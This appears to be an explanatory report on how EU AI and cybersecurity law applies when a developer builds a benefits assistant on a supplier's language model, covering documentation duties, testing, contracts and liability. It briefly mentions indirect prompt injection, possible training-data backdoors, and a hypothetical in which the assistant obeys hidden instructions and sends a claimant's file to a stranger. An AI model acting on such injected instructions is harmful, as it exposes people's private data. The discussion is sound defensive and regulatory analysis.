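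Most of these checks reveal little about a language model. An update history, for instance, does not show whether the updates made the model harder to deceive. The developer would have to test the model and compile its own record of faults, as with bought-in software in medical devices.

The duty also fits a downloaded model better than a rented one. The Act treats remote processing as part of the product if the manufacturer designed the remote software or is responsible for its design. A supplier's general-purpose service does not meet that condition, but the developer would still need to consider the service in its risk assessment.

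Two other provisions could cause more trouble. Products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and indirect prompt injection is a well-known weakness of language models. Under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions. The developer's best argument would be that the access-control module keeps a deceived model from reading or sending anything harmful. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be used for less time. Few suppliers keep a rented model available for that long, so the developer should plan from the start to replace it.

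Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets the Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The developer of the benefits version can therefore prepare one set of evidence for both laws, which fully apply to it within nine days of each other in December 2027. The evidence must still cover attacks specific to AI.

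### What the developer must obtain and what it can trust

None of these laws lists facts that a developer may safely take on trust. The developer has to decide which of the supplier's statements it can check and which it must accept because only the supplier has the evidence.

| What the developer needs | Basis | Whether the supplier's word is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limits, acceptable uses and technical details | Article 53 | Mostly, with tests on the office's own tasks |
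| Origin of the training data and protection of the training site | Article 53 for the data; written agreement for the rest | The developer can rarely check, so it should limit the damage a backdoor could do |
| Known failures and results of attack tests | Written agreement | No; repeat the tests with the assistant's own tools and instructions |
| Access for testing, with the supplier's filters on and off | Written agreement | Not a statement but the means of checking the others |
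| Notice of updates, security fixes and withdrawal | Written agreement; Cyber Resilience Act due diligence | No; check the version and test every change |

The written agreement is mandatory only for the benefits version. The developer of the ordinary assistant should try to negotiate the same terms, but has less bargaining power. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could send very sensitive material, such as unpatched weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the developer. The chip maker's report to card evaluators works similarly. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for sending material to a third party in this way, and the developer would still have to design safeguards against weaknesses it had not seen.

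### Who is liable if the documents are wrong

Suppose the supplier wrongly reports that its model almost never obeys hidden instructions, and the benefits assistant sends a claimant's file to a stranger.

The developer answers to the authorities for breaching Article 15. The supplier's documents do not transfer that responsibility, but a careful developer can cite them as evidence that it was not negligent, which affects the size of a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Such a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk a fine of up to €300,000.

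The Commission can fine the supplier, also up to €15 million or 3%, if it intentionally or negligently breached its duties under Article 53. A breach of the written agreement is harder to punish because the specific fines in the Act as adopted in 2024 apply to providers, importers, distributors and deployers of AI systems, but not to suppliers of parts. Penalties for suppliers therefore depend on national law. Different authorities would also handle the two cases. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive supervision of certain systems built on general-purpose models. That applies mainly where one company makes both the model and the system, so a national authority would supervise this developer.

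The claimant would probably turn to data protection law, under which the office is responsible for its files and may have to pay compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can make the manufacturer of a defective part liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. It is due to apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026. But it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, not the disclosure of a file as such.

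The developer would need a contract claim against the supplier to recover its own losses. Standard terms for rented models often limit the supplier's liability, and an open-source licence typically excludes it. The developer should therefore ask the supplier to warrant specific statements, such as the attack results for a named version. A refusal is useful evidence of how far the supplier trusts its own figures.

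### Industry's objections and the replies

Model suppliers object mainly to the uncertainty. Schnurr, whose paper received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, warns that suppliers may withhold their models from makers of high-risk systems if the duty to share information seems unclear or excessive. A supplier with thousands of customers could also receive many speculative requests. He gives no figures on how often suppliers have refused, and the duty does not yet apply, so the size of the problem is unknown. But refusals would most hurt developers in areas such as medicine and public services, who most need the information.

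Lawmakers have partly addressed this. The Act authorises the AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms as a common template for suppliers. The July amendment specified what an original provider must hand over when someone else turns its system into a high-risk one, but lawmakers did not add a similar list to Article 25(4), where the assistant's developer would need it.

TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that technology companies on both sides of the Atlantic have also lobbied for easier rules. When the delay was proposed, Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen replied that the Commission was making sure standards and guidelines were ready first, not backing down. The final law sets fixed dates, so it does not guarantee that the standards and guidelines will be ready. The duties will apply in December 2027 even if prEN 18282 is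 late, and developers would then have to show compliance directly against the general wording of Article 15.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly achieved a delay. She considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes more cosmetic than real. The changes are largely cosmetic for bought-in models, since the developer's responsibility is the same as before. Buyers also have reason to complain. In an ENISA survey reported by Help Net Security, 37% of organisations named managing supply-chain risk as the hardest requirement of NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. Most of their suppliers sell conventional software and services, which are much easier to check than a trained model.
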